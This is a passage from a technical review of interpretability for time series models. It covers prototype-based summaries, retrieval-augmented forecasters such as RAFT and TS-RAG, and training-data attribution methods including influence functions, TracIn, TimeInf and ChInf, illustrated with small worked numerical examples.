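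ProtoDash (Gurumoorthy et al., 2019) adds prototypes one at a time and gives each a non-negative weight to reduce the mismatch between the weighted prototypes and the dataset. A single quiet window with a large weight can therefore represent thousands of similar windows.

In the results below, coverage is the share of the four event types that appear in the summary, and the other figure is the share of chosen windows that contain any event.

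| Method | Coverage, 6 windows | Windows with an event, 6 windows | Coverage, 10 windows | Windows with an event, 10 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 16.7% | 25% | 12.5% |
| MMD-critic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 36% |
| ProtoDash | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| INSIGHTS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

INSIGHTS did best, but it covered only one more event type than ProtoDash in the smaller summaries and the same number with ten windows. A version of INSIGHTS that measured diversity without DTW missed one type at both sizes, which suggests that DTW helped. A single set of ten windows cannot produce the figures of 12.5% and 36%, so they must be averages or errors.

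The test also favours INSIGHTS because its utility functions detect trends, unusual values and sudden changes, which closely match the event types in the data. The synthetic dataset and the scores behind those functions come from the same earlier work by Eini-Porat. MMD-critic selects prototypes to represent the data as a whole, so when events are rare, a good set by its criterion may consist mostly of quiet windows.

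On 120 overnight EEG recordings, INSIGHTS covered 80% of the event types and every window it chose contained an event, while random choice found none. The utilities again used features designed for detecting EEG events, and signal-processing programs produced the event labels. MMD-critic and ProtoDash ran out of resources on a server with 500 GB of memory, even with only 30% of the recordings. Their running time grew quadratically with dataset size, while that of INSIGHTS grew roughly linearly. The practical advantage of INSIGHTS is therefore clearer than its advantage in quality.

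### A summary chosen without the model

The default utility functions use only the measured values, not the forecasts, so if an engineer replaces the forecaster, INSIGHTS selects the same windows and only the forecasts drawn over them change.

The summary can still teach a clinician something about the model, for example that its forecasts lagged behind several sudden drops in blood pressure. But the method selects situations that matter to the user, not those in which the model behaves unusually. If a forecaster fails every night during quiet stretches, the summary may well omit the fault because the default functions give those stretches low scores. The clinician also cannot estimate average accuracy from a set that mostly contains dramatic events.

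An engineer could add a utility function that scores the forecast error, or the disagreement between two forecasters, so that the choice of windows depends on the model. The summary would still show only what the forecaster does, not how it computes its output or which training data are responsible.

### Forecasting from similar past windows

In analogue forecasting, long used in weather prediction, the forecaster searches past records for a situation similar to the present one and uses what happened next as the forecast. For electricity demand, a program could find the past week most similar to the last seven days and copy the day that followed. The retrieved week then fully explains where the forecast came from, as with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. It may still be a poor guide, because similar pasts can have very different futures when the behaviour of a series changes over time,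 according to *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

Recent models combine retrieved windows with a trained forecaster. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, describe one called RAFT:

1. It slides a window along the training series and stores each stretch together with its continuation.
2. It subtracts an offset from each series to remove differences in level, then computes the correlation between the input and every stored stretch.
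3. It keeps the stretches with the highest correlations and averages their continuations, with weights proportional to exp(correlation / 0.1).
4. Linear layers combine this average with the input to produce the forecast.

The model also repeats the search on coarser versions of the series, made by averaging two or four steps at a time. On ten benchmark datasets, it outperformed the comparison models in 86% of cases on average.

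If RAFT retrieves two stretches with correlations of 0.95 and 0.90, it weights them 62% and 38%. Because all the later layers are linear, an engineer can split the forecast exactly into contributions from the input and each retrieved continuation, plus a constant. Showing only the retrieved stretches would leave out the input's contribution, which may be larger. Correlation, like z-normalisation, also ignores the size of fluctuations, so a week with the same pattern but half the fluctuation counts as a perfect match, although its continuation may fluctuate only half as much as it should.

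### Retrieval weights that do not measure contributions

In other models, the contributions are harder to separate. *TS-RAG* (2025) adds retrieval to a time series foundation model, a large model pretrained on series from many domains and then applied to new series. It finds the stored windows whose latent vectors are closest to the input's, converts their continuations into vectors, and combines these with the input's vector. The paper presents the retrieved windows as evidence for the forecast and their weights as a transparent indication of which windows mattered most.

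A retrieved window with a weight of 40% does not supply 40% of the forecast. Before the model applies the weights, an attention layer mixes the vectors, so each retrieved window's vector also contains information from the other windows and the input. The model then adds the input's original vector to the weighted sum. The paper supports its claims about interpretability with case studies, which show that the retrieved windows look similar to the input and that retrieval improved a particular forecast.

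In the configuration that uses the multi-domain archive, a retrieved window may not be a real episode, because the archive comes from a pretraining dataset that includes random combinations of series from different domains.

Some forecasting models add the retrieved examples to the input. *ECHO* (2026) notes that the benefit depends on how well the underlying model can use the examples. Displaying a retrieved example shows that the model received it, but not that it affected the forecast.

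*ROAR* (2026) reports more direct tests of whether retrieved windows matter, using TS-RAG and a similar model called Cross-RAG. The researchers gave each input the windows retrieved for a different input and left everything else unchanged. Compared with the foundation model alone, TS-RAG's squared error was 1.4% lower with the correct windows and 0.7% higher with the wrong ones. Cross-RAG's error was 3.3% lower with the correct windows and 12.9% higher with the wrong ones. The content of the retrieved windows therefore affects the forecasts.

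However, similarity did not indicate which window was useful. The researchers adjusted each window's continuation to the level and scale of the input and used it alone as a forecast. The most similar window gave the best forecast in the retrieved set no more often than a randomly chosen one would have, and the ranking by similarity was almost unrelated to the ranking by error. A caption that highlights "the most similar past case" may therefore direct the operator to a window that is no more informative than the others.

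ROAR's own model makes the combination easier to read. It computes

forecast = (1 − u) × base forecast + u × weighted average of adjusted continuations

where a trained component sets u between 0 and 1 for each input. If the base forecast is 100, the weighted average is 120 and u is 0.3, the result is 106, and an operator can see that the past cases raised the forecast by 6. But the base forecaster in the main design also uses the retrieved windows, so the 6 units may not be their entire effect.

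### When any other day would do

A retrieved window may improve a forecast for reasons largely unrelated to how closely it resembles the input. In *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval with a rule that repeats the last complete period, such as the previous day or week. They gave six trained forecasters only the last 12 time steps, which is three hours of data on one dataset of transformer temperatures. On that dataset, adding RAFT's retrieval reduced the forecasters' squared error by 21% on average, while repeating the previous day gave an error 44% lower than that of the forecasters without retrieval. The rule also beat the forecasters without retrieval on three of the other six datasets, though RAFT beat the rule on two of those three.

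Retrieval may help because a short input window often does not show the current position in the daily cycle or what the rest of the cycle looks like. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic series with a simple retrieval method of their own. When the pattern repeated regularly, retrieval reduced the error by 7% to 19% in the settings where it helped. When patterns recurred at random times, so there was no cycle to locate, the reduction was only 0.7% to 2.7%. The benefit also faded once the input window was long enough to cover the cycle.

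If a load forecaster retrieves a Tuesday in March, the operator should not assume that particular day was important, because the model may have needed only the usual daily pattern, which many other days could have supplied. The 12-step window is a deliberate stress test. RAFT normally uses much longer inputs, so this explanation may account for less of its benefit in ordinary use.

An engineer can check whether a forecast depends on a particular Tuesday by deleting every stored window and continuation that includes any part of that day, then running the forecast again without retraining. If another Tuesday takes its place and the forecast barely changes, the original was replaceable.

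This test captures a day's whole effect on the forecast only if the model was not trained on that day, as when a foundation model retrieves from a new dataset. RAFT retrieves from its own training series, so the deleted Tuesday also helped set the weights of the linear layers, and that influence remains until the engineer retrains the model without it.

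## What influence means when training data are ordered in time

Training-sample attribution estimates effects such as how deleting that Tuesday changes RAFT's weights and therefore its forecasts. Its standard methods treat the training data as separate items, each of which an analyst could remove without changing the others, but the values of a time series are harder to separate.

### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

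Leave-one-out retraining measures an item's effect directly, but it takes one extra training run per item, or 8,569 runs for the windows of the load record. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from robust statistics. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training item z under parameters θ, and let θ̂ minimise the average loss over all n items. Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

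(1/n)[L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] + ε L(z, θ)

At the new minimum, θ(ε), the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing z is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so

θ without z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

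Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the input gives the estimated change in that loss:

(1/n) ∇L(input, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

As with leave-one-out influence, a positive value means that the item helped.

The derivation of influence functions assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and parameters at its exact minimum. Neural network losses are not convex, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) benchmarked influence functions in *dattri*, a software library for attribution. The estimates matched the results of retraining well for linear models but hardly better than chance for neural networks.

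The formula also shows how influence differs from resemblance. Koh and Liang worked it out for a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Influence depends partly on the similarity between the training and test inputs, but it also gives more weight to training items that the model fits badly and to those that pull the parameters in a direction few other items constrain. One training image of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that another 7 was a 7, because the two images were very different by the model's measure.

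### TracIn and representer points

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which measures influence over the actual training run rather than a hypothetical one. In the ideal form of TracIn, the analyst records the loss on the input before and after every training step that uses item z, and adds up the reductions to get z's score. If each step uses one item, the scores of all the items sum exactly to the total fall in the input's loss during training.

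This would require knowing the input in advance, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. With wᵢ for the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ for the step size, the score is

Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, wᵢ) · ∇L(input, wᵢ)

Two items score highly if a step that reduces the loss on one also reduces the loss on the other. Garima and colleagues call items with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

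Representer points, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide up the model's output instead of its loss. The method needs a linear last layer trained with a penalty λ on its squared weights. When training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, the penalty's gradient exactly balances that of the loss, which makes the last layer's weights a sum over the training items. The score for an input with latent vector f is then

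Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × (derivative of item i's loss with respect to its score)

A training item with a positive term is excitatory, and one with a negative term is inhibitory. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that mistook an antelope for a deer. Some of the most inhibitory training images showed antelopes with other animals but were labelled as the other animals.

For a forecaster trained on squared error, αᵢ equals item i's forecast error divided by λn. A past week that the model fits perfectly therefore contributes nothing, even if its latent vector is identical to the input's and a nearest-neighbour display would rank it first.

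| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | How would the loss on this input change if the developer trained again without the item? |
| Influence function | What would that change be if the effect of a tiny reduction in weight continued in a straight line? |
| TracIn | How much did the training steps that used the item lower the loss on this input? |
| Representer points | How does the last layer's score for this input divide among the training items? |

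### One value in many windows

All four methods require a definition of an item. Of the 192 windows that share an hour in the middle of the load record, 168 use it as an input and 24 as part of the target. This split depends on the set-up. *Text-Conditioned Low-Rank Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models for Multimodal Forecasting* (2026) uses 96 past values to forecast 12 for daily environmental data, but only eight past values to forecast 12 for monthly economic data. If the windows advance one step at a time, a typical daily value is used mostly as an input, while a typical monthly value is used more often as a target. The same protocol lets a validation window include values from the training period in its input. Deleting such a value from the record would change both the fitted model and the input to the validation forecast.

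An influence function changes the weight of one term in the loss, but each term involves more than one hour. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) discuss the general problem in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*. In survival analysis, for instance, one patient can appear in the loss terms of many others, so changing one weight cannot represent the patient's removal. Leave-one-out retraining still makes sense in such cases, but only once the analyst has defined the loss without the patient.

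A series of five values is enough to show the difficulty: 4, 2, 1, 3, 1.5. The model is "next = θ × current", and training chooses the θ with the smallest squared error over the pairs (4, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 1.5). The solution is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared current values, or 17.5 / 30 = 0.583. The value 3 is the target in one pair and the input in another, so there are several ways to remove it:

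| What the analyst removes | θ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 |
| The pair (1, 3), where 3 is the target | 0.500 |
| The pair (3, 1.5), where 3 is the input | 0.619 |
| Both pairs | 0.500 |
| The value 3, closing the gap so that 1.5 follows 1 | 0.548 |
| The value 3, treating it as missing | 0.565 |

The last row is a maximum-likelihood fit that takes the first value as given. It still treats the values 1 and 1.5 as two time steps apart, so its prediction for the 1.5 is θ² × 1.

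The value 3 raises θ as a target and lowers it as an input. The two effects also interact. In the three pairs other than (1, 3), the target is exactly half the input, so once (1, 3) is removed, removing (3, 1.5) as well does not change θ.

Influence functions add a further error. In this model, the estimated change in θ from dropping a pair (x, y) is −x(y − θx) / 30. This gives θ as 0.503 without (1, 3) and 0.608 without (3, 1.5), both close to the true values. Adding the two changes predicts 0.528 for the joint removal, but the correct value is 0.500. The estimate still divides by 30, the sum of squares for the full data, although removing both pairs reduces that sum to 20. Influence functions for larger models have the same weakness because they use the Hessian of the full training set.

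Both the size and the direction of the value 3's effect therefore depend on how the analyst defines its removal. The 3 raised θ under most of these definitions and lowered it under one.

### A recording error or a real event

The right removal depends partly on how the unusual value arose. Statisticians distinguish an additive outlier, which affects only the recorded value, from an innovational outlier, a real shock from which the series continues. Take two variants of the example in which the fourth value is 30:

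- 4, 2, 1, 30, 0.25: a recording error. The true value was 0.5, and the series went on halving.
- 4, 2, 1, 30, 15: a real surge, which then halved like everything else.

The fitted θ is 0.052 for the first series and 0.532 for the second. The error damages both pairs that contain it, so the analyst should drop both or treat the value as missing. The surge damages only the pair (1, 30). The pair (30, 15) is good evidence that the series halves, so the analyst should keep it.

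In *Influential Observations in Time Series*, Peña (1984) showed for a broad family of linear models that additive outliers (recording errors) should be much more influential than innovational outliers (shocks). A very large additive outlier pulls all the estimated coefficients towards zero. Peña's influence measure for an additive outlier uses the values on both sides of it, whereas the measure for an innovational outlier uses only the value itself and those before it. He also notes that an outlier need not be influential.

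Bruce and Martin (1987), in *Leave-K-Out Diagnostics for Time Series*, define deletion as treating values as missing. They simulated 100 values from a model like the one above with θ = 0.4 and added an error of 4 to value 28, which lowered the estimate of θ to 0.17. When they deleted each value in turn and measured the change in this estimate, values 27, 28 and 29 all appeared influential. They call this smearing, and it occurs because deleting a neighbour also weakens the link to the faulty value. When they instead measured the change in the estimated noise variance, only value 28 stood out.

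Smearing can make a sound value look worse than the faulty ones beside it. Bruce and Martin calculated that when a sound value has an error on each side, its expected score, based on the change in θ, is always higher than that of either error and can be almost six times as large. Removing the top-ranked value would then delete the only correct one of the three.

### Conditional influence and within-structure deletion

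Künsch (1984), in *Infinitesimal Robustness for Autoregressive Processes*, gave influence functions a firm basis for autoregressive models, which predict each value from the preceding ones. He found that their influence function is not unique. In a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, an analyst can reassign influence from each value to the next without changing the total effect. Künsch chose a natural version, the influence of an additional observation given the previous ones.

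In the five-value series, this version assigns the influence of the pair (1, 3) to the value 3, and that of (3, 1.5) to the value 1.5. Each loss term counts once, under its newest value. The first value, 4, gets no score because it has no predecessor, although as an input it contributes 16 of the 30 in the denominator. These scores are not enough for an engineer deciding whether to delete a sensor reading, because the reading also served as history for later values. In *TimeInf*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) object that the conditional version ties a value's influence to one particular sequence of preceding values, so they average the influence over all the windows that contain the value.

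Ghosh, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models*, studied models with hidden states. A hidden Markov model, for example, assumes that an unobserved state, such as a patient's condition, moves from step to step and produces the measurements. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish two ways of leaving out a time point:

- Remove the measurement but keep the hidden state. The model still knows that a step passed between the neighbours, which suits a gap in the middle of a series.
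- Remove both. The links to the neighbouring states disappear as well, which suits points beyond the end of a series.

Keeping the state corresponds to treating the 3 as missing in the small example (0.565). Removing the state cuts the series in two, much like dropping both pairs (0.500). Ghosh and colleagues prove that the two schemes agree when the analyst removes a stretch at the end of a chain, but not in general. In the example, too, every way of removing the last value, 1.5, gives 0.619, because that value appears in only one pair.

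To avoid refitting the model for each removal, they put a weight on every time point and estimate how the parameters change with the weights, as an influence function does. The second derivatives take a lot of computation but are needed only once. For a group of time points, however, the method adds up the individual changes, so it can make the same kind of error as the sum that predicted 0.528. It also requires a model with explicit hidden states, which excludes transformers, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

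### Choosing the unit

A time point is only one possible unit. The choice determines what a removal means and which formulas apply:

- **Series.** If each training item is a separate recording and the recordings are independent, the standard influence function applies unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues call this leaving out a structure, as opposed to leaving out data within one. Beats from the same patient are not independent, so the better unit for a heartbeat classifier may be the patient.
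- **Window.** Each window has its own loss term, so the formulas work. The answer is of limited use if other windows contain the same hours.
- **Time point or stretch.** This is often what an engineer cares about, for example the afternoon when a sensor failed. It requires one of the definitions of removal above.
- **Channel.** *Lightweight Time Series Data Valuation on Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites work by Wang, Xie and Chen that estimates influence channel by channel. A network trained on 12 electrodes expects 12 inputs, so removing one means either changing the network or filling the channel with a constant.

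The choice of scheme also depends on the purpose. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) lists three prediction tasks for a time series: filling a gap, predicting an independent repetition of the series and forecasting the future. Forecasting needs a different scheme from the other two. To find out what a March reading contributed to a forecast issued in April, an analyst should not compare two models that were both trained on data from May.

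Preprocessing can enlarge the unit without anyone noticing. Forecasters often replace a series by its changes from one step to the next and from one season to the next. Bruce and Martin point out that a missing value then makes every difference that uses it unusable. With one difference of each kind, one missing hour removes four training values.

### Near-duplicate windows

Deleting one of several overlapping windows can understate its influence, because the others contain some of the same data. Garima and colleagues note that deleting one of several copies of an example is likely to have no effect, even if the copies are influential together. They see TracIn as having an advantage here because it credits each copy for the training steps that used it.

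Suppose the small model is fitted to the pairs (4, 2) and (2, 1) and ten copies of (1, 3), which gives θ = 1.333. Removing one copy lowers θ by 0.057, while removing all ten lowers it by 0.833, to 0.500. The influence-function estimate is a fall of 0.0556 per copy, which adds up to 0.556 for all ten, two thirds of the true effect.

Likewise, a day of faulty readings in the load record could shape the forecaster even though every window that contains it gets a low score. Bruce and Martin observed something similar with a patch of three faulty values. Deleting one value at a time barely revealed the patch, because the other two still had most of the influence. When they deleted three consecutive values at once, the patch stood out clearly. They recommend increasing the number of deleted values until the scores stop growing. Proietti (2003), in *Leave-k-out Diagnostics in State-Space Models*,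 derived an efficient algorithm for such deletions in a wider class of models.

An engineer cannot test every possible stretch of a year this way with a large network. A practical compromise is to score single windows, add up the scores by day, and retrain without the few highest-ranked days.

### When the regime changes

The general definition that Zhang and colleagues use assumes a stationary process. A factory closure, a new tariff or a replaced sensor violates this assumption, and the meaning of an influence score then depends on whether the forecast falls before or after the change.

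Suppose a record contains ten pairs (1, 0.5) from before a change and ten pairs (1, 0.9) from after it. The fit is θ = 0.7, which describes neither period. For a forecast in the new regime, each old pair counts as harmful, because removing it moves θ towards 0.9. If the old regime returns, the same pairs become helpful. All the readings are accurate, so an engineer who deletes the "harmful" ones may be deleting the only training data from conditions that will return.

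Removing the old regime altogether gives θ = 0.9. The ten influence estimates add up to only half of that change and predict 0.8. Their sum falls short because an influence function describes a small departure from the fitted model, and removing half of the history is a large one.

Peña warns that forecasts can be poor if the parameters depend heavily on a few values from events that will not be repeated. A high influence score can show that the model depends on such values, but judging whether the events will recur requires knowledge from outside the model.

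### Order in training is a separate matter

The order of measurements in a series need not match the order in which the model trains on the windows. A developer may shuffle the windows or feed them in chronological order, and this choice also changes their influence.

In the five-value example, let gradient descent start at θ = 0 and use each pair once, with a step size of 0.02. Including the pair (1, 3) raises the final θ by these amounts:

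| Position of (1, 3) in training | Effect on the final θ |
|---|---|
| First | 0.023 |
| Third, as in the series | 0.068 |
| Last | 0.104 |

Each later step partly undoes the earlier ones. The pair and its position in the series are the same in every row, but the pair's effect more than quadruples.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) measure this kind of effect in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* by asking what the final loss would be if a particular training step had left out the item and all other steps had used the same data. Influence functions cannot measure this because they use only the final model, so they give two copies of an item the same score wherever they occurred. In a language model trained on a small sample of text, influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long period, and rose again towards the end. Wang and colleagues also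 show that an item loses influence if similar items follow it. This loss may be strong with overlapping windows, because nearly every window is followed by similar ones in the same pass, but the experiment did not involve time series.

The sign of an example's influence can also change during training. In a small network studied by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, the item "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" while the network was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning later, when the network was separating mammals from birds. Leave-one-out retraining confirmed the pattern.

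The pair (3, 1.5) behaves the same way, raising θ while θ is below 0.5 and lowering it afterwards. For the new pair (2, 1.4), whose ideal θ is 0.7, TracIn gives (3, 1.5) a score of 0.504 − 0.014 = 0.49, using a step size of 0.01 and two checkpoints, at θ = 0 and the final θ = 0.583. The pair therefore appears to be a clear proponent. Leave-one-out retraining indicates the opposite, because without (3, 1.5), θ rises to 0.619 and the loss on the new pair falls from 0.054 to 0.026. The two methods disagree because TracIn counts the pair's contribution to early progress, which the other pairs would have produced anyway.

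Whether an influence score should reflect training order depends on its use. Garima and colleagues consider it an improvement that the checkpoint version ignores the order within a particular run, because another run would use a different order. But an engineer investigating why a deployed forecaster failed needs the history of the run that trained it. Someone deciding which data to collect or clean should average over several shuffled runs, since otherwise December may seem more important than January only because it came last in training.

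## Methods that trace time series predictions to training data

General attribution methods leave the analyst to decide what counts as a training item. Several recent methods for time series define the item in advance. TimeInf scores single time points, ChInf scores channels, and LTSV scores stretches of data for a time series foundation model. All three adapt the influence function or TracIn, and each adaptation changes what the scores mean.

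### TimeInf: from windows to time points

TimeInf, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, starts from a forecaster trained on overlapping windows, which they call blocks. The influence of a training block on a test block is

∇L(test block, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training block, θ̂)

Apart from the factor 1/n, this is the influence function with a block as the training item. A positive score again means that the training block helped. (Zhang and colleagues print the formula in two versions with opposite signs. Their appendices use the one in which a negative score marks a helpful block.)

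The TimeInf score of a time point is the average influence of all the training blocks that contain it. In the series 4, 2, 1, 3, 1.5, with the model "next = θ × current", the blocks are the four pairs of neighbouring values. With the factor 1/n included, their influences on the new pair (2, 1.4) are −0.041 for (4, 2), −0.010 for (2, 1), 0.075 for (1, 3) and −0.023 for (3, 1.5). Averaging them gives the third column of the table:

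| Value | Pairs that contain it | Influence on (2, 1.4) | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, 2) | −0.041 | 0.119 |
| 2 | (4, 2), (2, 1) | −0.026 | 0.063 |
| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 3) | 0.032 | 0.198 |
| 3 | (1, 3), (3, 1.5) | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| 1.5 | (3, 1.5) | −0.023 | 0.038 |

The surprising value in this series is the 3, but the 1 before it gets the highest influence score. Both belong to the only helpful pair, and the 1 scores higher because its other pair is less harmful. Averaging over blocks therefore spreads credit to neighbouring values, much like the smearing that Bruce and Martin found.

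The average also does not estimate the effect of deleting the point, because dropping every block that contains it changes the loss by roughly the sum of the block scores. For a point in 100 blocks, that sum is 100 times the average. Using the average instead of the sum does not change the ranking of points in the middle of a series, where every point lies in the same number of blocks, but it can change the ranking near the ends.

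To look for anomalies, Zhang and colleagues use self-influence, for which the training block and the test block are the same. They reason that normal data are little help in predicting an anomaly, so an anomalous stretch should have an unusually large effect on the loss for itself. For a linear model with squared error, the self-influence of a block is, up to a constant,

(forecast error)² × xᵀ [mean of xxᵀ]⁻¹ x

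where x contains the past values in the block. The second factor is large when those values are unusual. TimeInf with a linear model therefore amounts to detection by forecast error, with extra weight on errors that follow an unusual history.

### How well TimeInf finds anomalies

Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts each value from the preceding 100. They trained it on series that contained anomalies and ranked the points in the same series by self-influence. For multivariate data, they scored each channel separately and averaged the scores.

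They report two measures of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC) and F1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous point gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance level. F1 requires a cutoff score above which a point is flagged as anomalous. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged points that are anomalous, and recall, the share of anomalous points that are flagged.

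| Data | TimeInf AUC | Best other AUC | TimeInf F1 | Best other F1 | TimeInf run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR anomaly archive | 0.79 | 0.74 (DCdetector) | 0.23 | 0.34 (DCdetector) | 23.6 s |
| SMAP, satellite telemetry | 0.73 | 0.71 (block removal) | 0.34 | 0.37 (conditional influence) | 10.6 s |
| MSL, Mars mission telemetry | 0.72 | 0.70 (block removal, LSTM) | 0.35 | 0.34 (LSTM, DCdetector) | 6.2 s |
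| NAB-Traffic, road traffic | 0.64 | 0.62 (block removal) | 0.39 | 0.37 (hidden-state method) | 2.8 s |
| SMD, computer servers | 0.87 | 0.85 (block removal, conditional influence) | 0.25 | 0.42 (block removal) | 20.9 s |

Block removal retrains the model without any block that contains a given time point. Conditional influence is Künsch's version of the influence function, and the hidden-state method comes from Ghosh and colleagues. DCdetector is a transformer-based anomaly detector, and an LSTM is a recurrent network.

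TimeInf has the highest AUC on all five datasets, by 0.05 on the UCR archive and 0.02 on the others, but the highest F1 on only two. Zhang and colleagues write that the other methods scored below 0.65 in AUC on the UCR archive, but their own results list 0.74 for DCdetector.

The F1 comparison puts TimeInf at a disadvantage. Its cutoff came from a clustering algorithm that split the scores into two groups. The other methods were also tested with a cutoff based on the true number of anomalies, which is unknown in practice, and the better of the two results counted. Still, an engineer who wants an alarm rather than a ranked list needs a cutoff, and the low F1 on the UCR archive, where on average only 0.8% of points are anomalous, suggests that the clustering chose a poor one.

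TimeInf has a clearer advantage in speed. On the server data, it took 21 seconds, while block removal took 15,365. Isolation Forest is an older detector that flags points that random splits quickly separate from the rest. It was faster still, taking under a second on every dataset, but its AUC was lower.

TimeInf also had a higher AUC than block removal on all four datasets where block removal finished. Block removal retrains the model to measure the effect that TimeInf estimates by summing block scores, so TimeInf's higher AUC must come from something other than a more accurate estimate of influence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that block removal does worse because removing a point also removes too much other data. With 1,000 blocks of 100 steps, for example, removing one point removes every block that contains it, or 10% of the training blocks.

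On seven further datasets, TimeInf never had the best AUC. On data from a water treatment plant it reached 0.61, compared with 0.87 for Isolation Forest. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to unreliable labels and show convincing examples, such as a series of Twitter mentions with an obvious disturbance that nobody had labelled as an anomaly. But wrong labels affect every detector, so they explain the results only if they lowered TimeInf's AUC more than that of the other detectors, which a few plotted examples cannot establish.

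Zhang and colleagues also caution that TimeInf gains little over other attribution methods on data with many channels, and they leave open whether the data or the method is responsible. A linear model that relates 100 channels to one another over 100 time steps has a million parameters, too many to estimate well from most records. Scoring each channel separately avoids this problem but misses anomalies in which each channel's values are normal on their own and only their combination is unusual.

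### Removing helpful blocks from a forecaster's training data

An appendix to the TimeInf paper reports a test that is closer to attribution. Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 consecutive points from a longer series and split them in time order into 3,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They scored each training block of 100 points by its average influence on the validation blocks. Then they removed the blocks one at a time, most helpful first, and retrained a linear forecaster after each removal. If the scores are right, accuracy should fall quickly.

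They repeated this 100 times on each of four datasets: road traffic, solar power, electricity use and exchange rates. Accuracy fell faster with TimeInf than with two general data valuation methods, KNN Shapley and Data-OOB. On the traffic data, removing 30% of the blocks lowered R², the share of the variation that the forecasts explain, by more than 10% with TimeInf and by less than 2% with the other methods. When the researchers removed the least helpful blocks first, TimeInf identified them correctly on most datasets but not on the solar data.

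This is better evidence than the anomaly tests because it compares the scores with the results of retraining. However, it tests only the scores of whole blocks, not the averaging that produces a score for a single time point. The forecaster was also linear, and influence functions are known to work well for linear models.

### ChInf: influence between channels

TracIn gives one score to a pair of multivariate windows. Wang, Xie and Chen (2024), in *Channel-wise Influence*, divide this score among the channels. If the loss is a sum over channels, its gradient is also a sum, so the product of two gradients splits into one term for every pair of channels. With step size η, the influence of channel i of the training window on channel j of the test window is

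η ∇L(training channel i, θ̂) · ∇L(test channel j, θ̂)

The method became known as ChInf with the later conference paper, *Channel Matters* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a hospital model has two parameters and forecasts heart rate and breathing. In a training window, the gradient is (3, 0) for heart rate and (−3, 1) for breathing. In a test window, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With η = 1, the influences are:

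| | On heart rate in the test window | On breathing in the test window |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate in the training window | 3 | 0 |
| Breathing in the training window | −3 | 1 |

TracIn adds these values together and gets 1, which makes the training window look mildly helpful. The table shows that the window's heart rate channel improved the heart rate forecast, while its breathing channel worsened that forecast by the same amount.

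A channel's score covers only that channel's term in the loss. In a model that mixes channels, the breathing record is also an input to the heart rate forecast, and the heart rate score includes that contribution. The breathing score therefore does not estimate the effect of the hospital no longer recording breathing. It comes closer to doing so in models such as PatchTST, which forecast each channel from its own past.

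For anomaly detection, Wang and colleagues trained networks on normal data and gave each test window the highest self-influence of any of its channels. They compared this with the usual score, which is the network's error on the window. The figures are F1 scores in percent:

| Method | SWaT | SMD | SMAP | MSL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-LSTM, usual error | 82.9 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 46.3 | 43.9 |
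| GCN-LSTM, ChInf | 82.9 | 58.8 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| iTransformer, usual error | 83.7 | 55.9 | 39.6 | 45.5 | 48.8 |
| iTransformer, ChInf | 84.0 | 59.1 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 50.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 83.3 | 57.2 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 50.1 |

SWaT and WADI are records from water systems. GCN-LSTM combines a graph network with a recurrent one, and iTransformer uses attention between channels. ChInf improved F1 in nine of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, with the largest gains on SMAP. On SWaT and WADI, it was less than one point ahead of principal component analysis, a much older method. In an ablation on SMAP and SMD, self-influence computed over whole windows did worse than the usual error, so the division into channels matters.

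Despite its name, the self-influence score in these results does not attribute predictions to training samples. It is η times the squared length of the test window's own gradient, which measures how strongly the network would react if it trained on that window. The test window was never in the training set, and past windows affect the score only through the trained parameters.

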